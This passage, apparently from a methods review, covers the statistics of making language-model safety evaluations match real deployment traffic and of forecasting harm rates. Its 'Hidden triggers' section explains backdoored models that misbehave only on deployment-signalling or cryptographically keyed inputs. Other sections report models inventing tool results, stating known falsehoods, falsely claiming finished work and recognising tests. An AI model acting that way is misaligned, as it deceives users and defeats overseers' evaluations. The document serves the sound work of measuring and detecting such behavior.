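An analyst who has measured an MMD instead of a total variation distance can use a similar bound. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* defines the MMD as the largest difference in averages over all functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm, written ‖h‖, measures how large and how abruptly varying a function is, as judged by the kernel. Dividing h by its norm gives a function with norm 1, so

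|E_P[h] − E_Q[h]| ≤ MMD(P, Q) × ‖h‖.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of kernel methods, describes both total variation distance and the MMD as the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over some class of functions. For total variation distance, the class can be all functions with values between 0 and 1, which includes every possible harm function. For the MMD, the class includes only functions that are simple as measured by the kernel.

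With the same-topic kernel, the norm is the square root of the sum of the topics' squared harm rates. In the earlier three-topic example, the MMD was 0.75, with health making up 70 percent of the evaluation set and 10 percent of traffic. If the model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of health questions and to no other questions, the norm is 0.1 and the bound is 7.5 percentage points. The true gap is 6 points, so the bound is fairly close in this case.

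The bound works much less well with embeddings. Suppose adding a code word to a prompt turns a harmless reply into a harmful one but moves the prompt's embedding by only a hundredth of the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. Any function that rises from 0 to 1 over that distance has a norm of at least 100, so an MMD of 0.01 limits the gap in harm rates only to 1, the largest gap possible. The required norm grows without limit as the two embeddings get closer. A function with a true jump has an infinite norm, because every function with a finite norm under this kernel is continuous. If the two prompts have the same embedding, no function of the embedding can describe the model's behavior on both.

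The developer also cannot know the norm in advance. Calculating it requires knowing how the model behaves on every input, including untested ones, and a developer who knew that could calculate the harm rate directly.

Switching back to total variation doesn't avoid the problem. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) explains that a large MMD implies a substantial total variation distance, but a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small one. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), the MMD equals the root-mean-square gap between the two distributions' averages of a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process with the same kernel, so a small MMD means the gap is usually small for such functions. A random function of this kind may be a reasonable model of a behavior that varies gradually with the subject of a request,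 such as reply length, but it is a poor model of harm triggered by a code word.

### What a clean sample adds

So far we have assumed that the harm rate under Q is known exactly, but a developer has to estimate it from a sample. If the true rate is p, the probability of no harmful outputs in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. For 520 prompts, this gives Kaur's figure of 0.57 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n for any large sample, which statisticians call the rule of three.

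The limit on the harm rate in deployment is the sampling limit plus the distance. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses and the certified distance is 1 percent, the harm rate in deployment is at most 1.57 percent. If each limit has 95 percent confidence, their sum is guaranteed only 90 percent confidence, since either could be wrong. To keep 95 percent overall, the developer can use 97.5 percent for each, which raises the sampling limit from 0.57 to 0.71 percent and the total to 1.71 percent.

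Related prompts weaken the limit further. If the 520 prompts provide only as much information as 153 independent ones, as in Kaur's example of prompt families, the sampling limit is roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence between prompts directly.

A harmful model can also get a clean result and be certified. Kaur calls the probability of this the false-certification probability. The table gives it for several harm rates and sample sizes, assuming independent prompts.

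| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An evaluation needs about 300,000 prompts, all with harmless responses, to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result would support a claim about deployment only if Q and P matched exactly.

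Clean results are much more informative about common harms than rare ones. Suppose someone considers harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent equally likely. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean prompts reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result reduces it only to about 44 percent.

For rarer harms, Kaur suggests that improving the attacks is more efficient than adding prompts. In an illustrative case, an expert's attack campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed prompt set would take about 4,400 prompts if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in a thousand and the acceptable one on half as many. But the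 campaign tests whether an attacker can produce the harm, and its result doesn't show how often the harm occurs in ordinary traffic.

### When the same input leads to different behavior

All these bounds assume that h is the same function in the evaluation and in deployment. Let h_Q(x) be the probability of harm when the model receives x during the evaluation, and h_P(x) the probability when it receives x in real use. The difference in harm rates then has two parts:

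E_P[h_P] − E_Q[h_Q] = (E_P[h_Q] − E_Q[h_Q]) + E_P[h_P − h_Q].

The part in parentheses comes from different inputs, and the total variation distance limits it. The other part comes from different behavior on the same inputs, which comparing Q with P cannot measure. If a change in the model's surroundings makes it behave harmfully on 2 percent of all inputs, and it used to handle those inputs safely, the harm rate rises by 2 points even when P and Q are identical.

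Tools are an obvious source of such changes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulation before customers use them. In the simulation, tools that change something, such as an account, return synthetic responses, so the tests don't cover the real systems' behavior, delays, or side effects. A customer's request to cancel a card could be identical in both settings, but the simulated tool might return a success message at once, while the real one might time out after canceling the card. The agent might then tell the customer that the card still works. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because of a mismatch between environments.

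Memory has a similar effect. An assistant that stores facts about its users may answer "what dose should I take?" differently after a user has mentioned a medical condition in an earlier conversation. A change to the system prompt can alter the answer for every user. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, can also matter. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies experiments that use language models in place of human subjects, notes that changing the temperature in deployment adds a further source of distribution shift.

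Williams and colleagues' method may also miss how users and the model adapt to each other over later turns, because it regenerates only the next response in a conversation. For example, a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request until the model complies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat, but it is weaker evidence for coding agents, whose early mistakes can change the files they work on for hours.

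The developer can restore the assumption by counting everything that affects the response as part of the input, including the system prompt, stored memories, tool states and sampling settings. The bound then holds again, but Q and P are likely to be further apart, and much of this information may be missing from the logs. The A/B testing paper instead measures the distance between joint distributions of inputs and outputs. Applied to harm, such a distance would also cover changes in behavior, but measuring it would require the new model's outputs in real use, which don't exist before release.

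### Hidden triggers

A model could also behave differently in response to inputs that indicate it is in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves limits on how well an evaluator can estimate harm in this case from the model's outputs alone. In the paper's setup, certain trigger inputs switch on a hidden variable inside the model. These inputs make up at most a fraction ε of evaluation inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. On all other inputs, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's.

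Take ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.5, and suppose the model is always harmful on triggers and never otherwise. A random sample of 520 evaluation prompts contains no trigger 95 percent of the time. The developer then sees the same clean record for the triggered model as for a safe one and has to give both the same estimate, although their true harm rates are 50 percent and zero. Srivastava's lower limit on the expected error, for whichever of the two models the evaluator estimates worse, is

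(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where m is the number of prompts and L is the difference in harm between trigger and other inputs, here 1. In this example the limit is about 12 percentage points.

This result doesn't undermine evaluations whose inputs match deployment. The hidden variable is a function of the input, so the trigger inputs form a set like any other, and δ − ε can't exceed TV(P, Q). If the distance is at most 1 percent, triggers that make up 0.01 percent of the evaluation can make up at most 1.01 percent of deployment. The large gap in the chatbot example therefore requires a large difference between P and Q. Srivastava also gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Comparing the weather in the two datasets would reveal the problem. A code word would be much harder to find, because the analyst's features might not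 record it.

Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. The proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so every new query has the same small chance of hitting one. The lower limit on the error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 2.4 in 100,000 for the numbers above. It contains ε instead of δ because random triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in evaluation. The limit therefore applies even when P and Q are identical, and it is still more than twice a target of 1 in 100,000.

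A third theorem uses cryptography to construct the largest possible gap. Every deployment input carries a value that only someone with a secret key can compute, and the model misbehaves when it detects that value. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of constructing such an input. The theorem assumes that the evaluator has no deployment inputs, but anyone who runs a two-sample test must have some. Since every deployment input is a trigger, replaying one would expose the behavior. The argument holds again if the triggers first appear after release, because past traffic can't contain them.

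The theorems also rely on a strong assumption that a model with a trigger behaves exactly like a safe one on inputs without the trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that they concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. An extension to triggers that only partly change the output contains an error. Its bound for evaluators who choose their queries falls to zero in the case where it should match the main theorem. The main theorems don't depend on this extension.

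As a remedy, Srivastava proposes probes that read the hidden variable from the model's internal states. By the paper's formula, a probe that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input needs about 1.5 million deployment inputs to estimate the harm rate to within 1 point with 95 percent confidence. A developer who can run the model on deployment inputs and grade its answers reliably would need only about 18,400 for the same guarantee. Probes are more useful when graders can't recognize the harm, or when they can reveal that a trigger exists before anyone has seen it activate.

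### What a match supports

A close match is most useful for behaviors that are common compared with the certified distance. Suppose a model cites a source that doesn't support its claim in 2,000 of 10,000 independent evaluation prompts, and the developer has certified a distance of at most 1 percent with 97.5 percent confidence. If the model behaves the same way in both settings, the rate in deployment is between 18.1 and 21.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, after allowing for sampling error as well. If the model had done this in only 10 of the prompts, the same method would give a range from zero to about 1.2 percent, with the upper end about twelve times the observed rate.

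A match can also support a comparison between two models. The difference between their harm probabilities on an input lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between their harm rates can change by at most twice the total variation distance between evaluation and deployment. If one model's rate is 5 points lower on the evaluation and the distance is 1 percent, its rate is at least 3 points lower in deployment, before allowing for sampling error.

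These calculations leave out changes in behavior, which can affect forecasts even when they start from real conversations, as OpenAI's did. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results in 198 of every 100,000 responses, and measured 207. For falsely claiming to have finished a task, they predicted 281 and measured 259. But they predicted 127 cases of knowingly presenting false information as fact, and measured 322. A 1 percent bound would have covered all of these errors, which are below 0.2 percentage points, but the last forecast was less than half the measured rate. A developer who reports a rate should therefore add an allowance for changes in behavior, based on how far its earlier forecasts were from the rates it measured after release.

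## Reweighting evaluations and replaying real traffic

A developer whose evaluation set fails a two-sample test can reply that the set was meant to differ from traffic. Attacks and sensitive requests are rare in ordinary use, so an evaluation with the same mix as traffic would spend nearly all its prompts on harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can change the measured violation rate. GPT-5.5 gave disallowed output on 17.8 percent of harassment prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. When OpenAI instead replayed conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, it estimated that about 0.056 percent of responses would violate its harassment policy, a rate lower by a factor of about 320.

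The reply is partly right, because a developer can estimate a harm rate under P without making Q equal to P. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and then count each of them for less. But the method requires coverage, meaning that every kind of input in P has some chance of appearing in Q, and known weights, meaning that the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input is in P than in Q. OpenAI's difficult prompts probably fail the second requirement, because it is hard to say how likely any given user request was to be included.

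### Importance weighting

In the three-topic example, traffic is 60 percent coding, 30 percent writing and 10 percent health, while the evaluation set is 20, 10 and 70 percent. Importance weighting multiplies each evaluation result by r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the input's frequency in traffic divided by its frequency in the evaluation set. The weights are 3 for coding, 3 for writing and 1/7 for health.

Suppose the evaluation has 1,000 prompts, and the model responds harmfully to 4 of the 200 coding prompts, 70 of the 700 health prompts, and none of the other 100. The unweighted harm rate is 7.4 percent. With weights of 3 for coding prompts and 1/7 for health prompts, one coding failure counts as much as 21 health failures. The weighted total is 4 × 3 + 70 × 1/7 = 22, so the estimated harm rate in traffic is 2.2 percent.

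Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted prompts can determine the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over the weights of all the prompts. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,714, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 368. The squares appear because multiplying a result by w multiplies its variance by w². *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which derives deployment-weighted scores for language models, has the same squared weights in its formula for the estimation error.

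The figure of 368 applies to a behavior unrelated to topic. If the model responds harmfully to 10 percent of health questions and to nothing else, the 1,000 evaluation prompts give as precise an estimate as about 7,450 inputs drawn from traffic, because the evaluation oversamples health questions. If it responds harmfully only to 2 percent of coding requests, the same prompts are equivalent to about 330 inputs. Oversampling therefore makes a frequency estimate more precise when the developer has correctly guessed which topics produce harmful responses, and less precise otherwise.

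Weighting by topic also assumes that the evaluation's health prompts resemble users' health questions. If the developer wrote the health prompts as attacks, the weighted rate will be too high, even if the share assigned to health is correct. Yu and colleagues' estimate for self-harm requests in WildChat relied on the same assumption.

An analyst can get finer weights from a classifier trained to separate the two samples. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from traffic, the weight is p/(1 − p). In the three-topic example, the best classifier gives coding a probability of 75 percent, so the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as before.

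However, finer weights become extreme when the evaluation is easy to recognize. In the least recognizable group of traditional evaluations that Williams and colleagues tested, OpenAI's detector classified 1.1 percent of trajectories as real use, compared with 94.6 percent of real conversations. To match traffic, the weights would have to raise the share classified as real from 1.1 to 94.6 percent, which would give those trajectories an average weight of 86. A set of 1,000 trajectories would then have an effective sample size of at most about 12, and a single harmful response among the 11 classified as real would add 8.6 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. If the detector classified every trajectory in a group as an evaluation, no weights could make that group match traffic.

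### Inputs the evaluation never draws

If 5 percent of traffic now consists of tasks for a coding agent and the evaluation contains none, Q(x) is zero for these tasks. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then undefined, and there are no results to reweight. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* assumes that this case does not occur, and that inputs with the same recorded characteristics produce the same distribution of outcomes in evaluation and deployment.

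Analysts cannot detect the gap from the effective sample size, which is still 368 if the other three topics keep their relative shares. They could detect it from the average weight, which falls from 1 to 0.95, but many divide by the sum of the weights, which hides the shortfall. Their estimate would still be 2.2 percent, while the true harm rate could be anywhere from 2.1 percent, if the agent tasks are all harmless, to 7.1 percent, if they are all harmful.

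To narrow that range, the developer has to write some agent tasks, test the model on them, and combine the results according to the share of traffic they represent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that publishers of public benchmarks report scores weighted by the mix of tasks in a few standard settings, along with a separate module for rare but serious failures. For example, the paper suggests treating BIG-bench, a collection of 204 deliberately varied tasks, as a module for unusual queries and mixing it with a main benchmark in proportion to π, the share of such queries in use. If a model fails on 2 percent of ordinary queries and 30 percent of unusual ones, and π is 1 percent, its overall failure rate is about 2.3 percent. Anyone who cares mainly about unusual queries can still use the 30 percent figure.

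### Stratified sampling for rare harms

The safest way to know the weights is to choose them through stratified sampling. The developer sorts real traffic into groups, called strata, samples more heavily from the riskier ones, and weights each stratum's results by its actual share of traffic.

Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of conversations as sensitive, and the model responds harmfully to one in 1,000 of these and to no others. The overall harm rate is then one in 100,000. A plain random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one harmful response on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. If the developer instead draws 50,000 flagged and 50,000 unflagged conversations, it can expect about 50 harmful responses, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 14 percent.

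That precision applies only to harm the classifier catches, and the limit on harm it misses is much looser. After 50,000 clean responses in the unflagged stratum, the 95 percent upper limit on harm there is still about six per 100,000, six times the rate from the flagged stratum. A single harmful response among those 50,000 would triple the overall estimate.

Weighting can also change which model looks best. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of how well language models detect money laundering, keeps every illicit transaction from a much larger dataset but only some of the legal ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of illicit transactions that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In one of the two datasets, the large model Qwen3.5-397B had the best score on the compact set, 50.6 percent. After weighting to the full dataset, where 0.1232 percent of transactions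 are illicit, a smaller Qwen model had the best score, 0.2525 percent, compared with 0.2460 percent for flagging every transaction. The scores fall because each legal transaction in the compact set represents many in the full dataset, so weighting multiplies the false alarms.

Developers can apply the same idea to outputs, because a model may respond safely to a prompt 9,999 times and harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a second model that is more likely to misbehave, then weights each response by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimate fails if the second model does not produce the same kinds of harm as the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift sampling toward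 partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to project from a small evaluation set to the scale of a deployment. Methods that start from a fixed prompt do not show how often users send that prompt, so a developer still needs a sample of traffic.

### How deployment simulation works

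Williams and colleagues start from that sample. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developer draws user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that turn.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that the developer isn't yet tracking.
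4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for each category of misbehavior. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grader to real responses and compares the two rates.

Because the conversations come from real traffic in their natural proportions, every weight is 1 if traffic doesn't change between sampling and release.

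Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Like the samples discussed earlier, these exclude business customers and several other kinds of traffic. GPT-5 graded the final response in each conversation for 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of misaligned behavior, such as falsely claiming to have done work.

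The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They improved the pipeline after the release and registered revised forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before release.

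### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover only disallowed content. The other assumed that each rate would not change from the previous release.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so for seven (54 percent). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. If the methods were equally good, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so that method could not predict a change.

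The researchers used data from three earlier models to convert results on the difficult prompts into rates. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating those models' results to their measured rates. The table compares all the methods for seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | Simulation | Previous release's rate | Difficult prompts | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
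|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | – | 206.8 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 127.2 | 267.7 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | – | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about nonviolent wrongdoing, so the forecast from those prompts was 16 times too low. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the difficult-prompt forecasts in six of nine categories. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

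Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any method that preserves their order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous release's rates. The median error, which OpenAI puts at a factor of 1.5, is more informative.

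The simulation did not forecast better overall than the previous release's rates (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed count, which gives common misbehavior the most weight. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but much worse on known falsehoods. Without that category, its total would have been better than that of the previous release's rates, though much of its score came from one successful forecast, for tool results.

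In eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous release's rate did. It did so in only three of the nine categories that changed less. The simulation therefore did better where accuracy matters most, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after release. Selecting categories with large changes also disadvantages the simpler method, which uses the old rate as its prediction and so is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11.

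### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast. Such an error could arise because users' conversations had changed since they were sampled, or because the replay environment differed from the real product.

To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used their replays of GPT-5.4 on old prefixes, from GPT-5.2's deployment, and new ones, from its own. The new prefixes became available only after release. The total error is then a product of two factors:

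forecast / measured rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / measured rate).

The first factor compares two replays that differ only in their inputs. The second compares a replay with real use on inputs from the same deployment, so it reflects the effect of the environment. The two factors can partly cancel. For example, if changed inputs multiply a forecast by 1.5 and the environment divides it by three, the forecast ends up at half the true value.

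The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Changed inputs alone never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the production system, which they have since fixed. Removing personal information may be another cause. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that this step may make the grader flag false statements where there are none, and may affect one model more than another.

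A two-sample test on inputs can address only the first factor. Even if the old and new prefixes had come from exactly the same distribution, the forecast for calculator hacking would still have been at least eight times too low. In these experiments, an input test would therefore have measured the smaller part of the problem. This might not hold for a hand-written evaluation set, whose inputs differ from real traffic much more than one release's conversations differ from the next's.

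A developer can measure the environment's effect before release by replaying the current model on its own recent traffic and comparing the results with what the model actually did. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some errors were small enough that they could have been noise, but several were too large. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline too much since making them. To complete the fifth step, a developer has to keep the old pipeline running until the results come in.

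Replaying two models in the same environment can cancel some of the error. The simulated harassment rate was too low for both GPT-5.4 (36.5 per 100,000 against a measured 63.4) and GPT-5.2 (37.6 against 56.0). Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is closer to the measured rate. The correction works only if the environment affects both models equally. Across the nine categories of disallowed content that the difficult prompts cover, it would have improved four forecasts, worsened three and left two almost unchanged.

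OpenAI relies on such comparisons for coding agents. In a replay of staff tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-6 Astra received 34. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of trajectories, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so the simulation did not affect the two models equally. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Real use gives some support to an earlier comparison, in which the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior from Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol.

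### Forecasts from WildChat

Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting misbehavior forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing.

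Almost any two-sample test would distinguish WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, from ChatGPT traffic in 2026. Yet with WildChat inputs, average errors were within a factor of three for most categories, so failing such a test is a poor reason to discard a set of inputs. Recent traffic reduced the average error but did not come close to eliminating it, as one would expect if much of the error comes from the environment.

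Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate where it has the least coverage. Sheahan and Carroll found that the average error for the six categories they identified as most connected to agents, such as misreporting tool results, was about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few very large misses can dominate an average like this, but the forecasts for these six were also significantly worse on a separate score designed for rare events. An outside researcher could weight WildChat's topics to match published figures on current use, but weighting can't add the long agent sessions that WildChat lacks.

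Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned behavior. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for these categories from 2.5 to 3.1 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found it was about three times as large.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing program, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are artificial and target serious misbehavior, while WildChat consists mostly of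 short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure a general quality of the models, or that common failures may drive Petri's overall scores. In either case, evaluations whose inputs differ greatly from real traffic may still rank models correctly, even if they can't show how often the misbehavior will occur.

### What past conversations cannot contain

Replaying traffic solves the coverage problem only for requests that people already make. If a new model can control a user's phone and the old one could not, no old conversation contains a request to do so. Sampling more old conversations or reweighting them won't help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. To cover a new feature, the developer has to write its own tests and estimate how often people will use the feature.

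People also adapt to a new model, for example by giving it harder tasks or no longer checking its work. Replay misses this because the users' messages are already fixed. The factor of 2.5 for changed inputs includes both this adaptation and the effect of continuing conversations that an older model helped write. However, it covers only the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which are fairly similar models.

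OpenAI also does not expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehavior must be more common than that to be found. In the study of GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real responses. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that the audit would reliably find only those occurring at least once in about 35,000 responses. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic. The only evidence that it works is that it retrospectively found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was relatively common.

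## Repeated testing, reporting and outside checks

An equivalence test at the 5 percent level wrongly passes an evaluation set that lies exactly at the margin at most 5 percent of the time, but that limit applies to a single attempt. If a developer rewrites the prompts after each failure and tests them against a new sample of traffic, without bringing them any closer to real use, the chance of a false pass within eight attempts can reach 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. The risk is greater if the developer uses an ordinary two-sample test and treats any nonsignificant result as a match. If that test has 80 percent power to detect the mismatch, the chance of a false pass within eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent.

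### Tuning against a test

Keeping the version with the best score adds another error. Suppose a judge would mistake each of eight versions for real traffic in 40 percent of pairs. If the developer scores each version on 100 separate pairs, the best score will average about 47 percent, but the winning version would score only about 40 percent on a new sample.

Rewriting an evaluation can also improve its realism score by removing only the cues that the test detects. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI evaluation discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. The draft applies the law to systems optimized for a benchmark, but the law applies equally to evaluations optimized for a realism score.

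For example, Williams and colleagues used AI agents to tune OpenAI's tool simulator over eight rounds. The agents revised the prompts of both the simulator and the judge, alternating between raising the simulator's win rate and strengthening the judge. This is better than tuning against a fixed judge, because the judge gets new chances to find the remaining flaws. But the final win rate of nearly 50 percent was measured against a judge that was part of the tuning. A classifier trained on new pairs of real and simulated examples might still tell them apart easily.

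In critique refinement by Ahlqvist and colleagues, copies of the model under test both guided the revisions and judged the finished audit. This is reasonable because the question is whether that model recognizes the test. But the audits may have improved mainly on the cues the model mentions when asked, while other cues still affect its behavior.

The researchers did guard against lucky selection in a related experiment. They used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits with many branches and kept the most realistic branch, judged against real transcripts that were not in the reported comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branches had a win rate of 18 percent, compared with 28 percent for critique refinement.

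A developer can take the same precaution by setting aside some traffic before tuning begins and using it only for the final test. If it wants to allow eight attempts, it can divide the significance threshold by eight. In the earlier example with a margin of 10 percentage points, this raises the number of inputs needed per side from about 430 to about 710.

The developer can use one traffic sample for all eight attempts if someone else holds it and reports only "pass" or "fail". If the developer stops at the first pass, it revises knowing only that its earlier versions failed, so it can't fit its revisions to the details of the sample. If it also sees the p-value or the misclassified inputs, it needs new traffic for each attempt.

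The final judge should also be new, such as a model from another company or a classifier trained after tuning ends. The developer should register the margin, representation, test and number of attempts in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a scoring rule for their forecasts, so readers can tell they didn't choose it after seeing the results.

### Monitoring traffic after release

Traffic changes after release, so a developer may want to repeat the comparison every week. With ordinary p-values, each repeat raises the chance of a false positive. If an analyst tests the accumulated data at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent. It approaches 100 percent if testing continues indefinitely.

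Sequential tests control the false positive rate however often the analyst looks. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, treat the comparison as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and draws one traffic input x and one evaluation input y at a time. Before seeing each pair, the analyst uses the earlier pairs to choose a scoring function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2. The analyst then multiplies the wealth by

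1 + g(x) − g(y).

If Q and P are the same, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the expected value of this factor is 1 and the wealth doesn't grow on average, whatever g is. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check after every pair and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

In the three-topic example, coding and writing make up 90 percent of traffic and 30 percent of the evaluation. Let g be 0.25 for those two topics and −0.25 for health. The wealth rises by half when the traffic input is about coding or writing and the evaluation input is about health, which happens in 63 percent of pairs. It falls by half in the opposite case, which happens in 3 percent, and otherwise stays the same. Eight gains without a loss take the wealth past 20, to 25.6. On average, the test needs about 14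 pairs to reach 20. In practice the analyst has to learn g from the data, so the test takes longer. Researchers are still working on how to choose the bets, for example in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026).

A developer that compares post-release traffic with its evaluation set in this way will soon run out of prompts, because 520 prompts provide only 520 pairs. It can write more prompts by the same process or, if it showed before release that the evaluation set resembled a large sample of traffic, compare new traffic with that sample instead. It should also draw only one conversation per user, because the guarantee assumes that earlier pairs don't help predict the next one.

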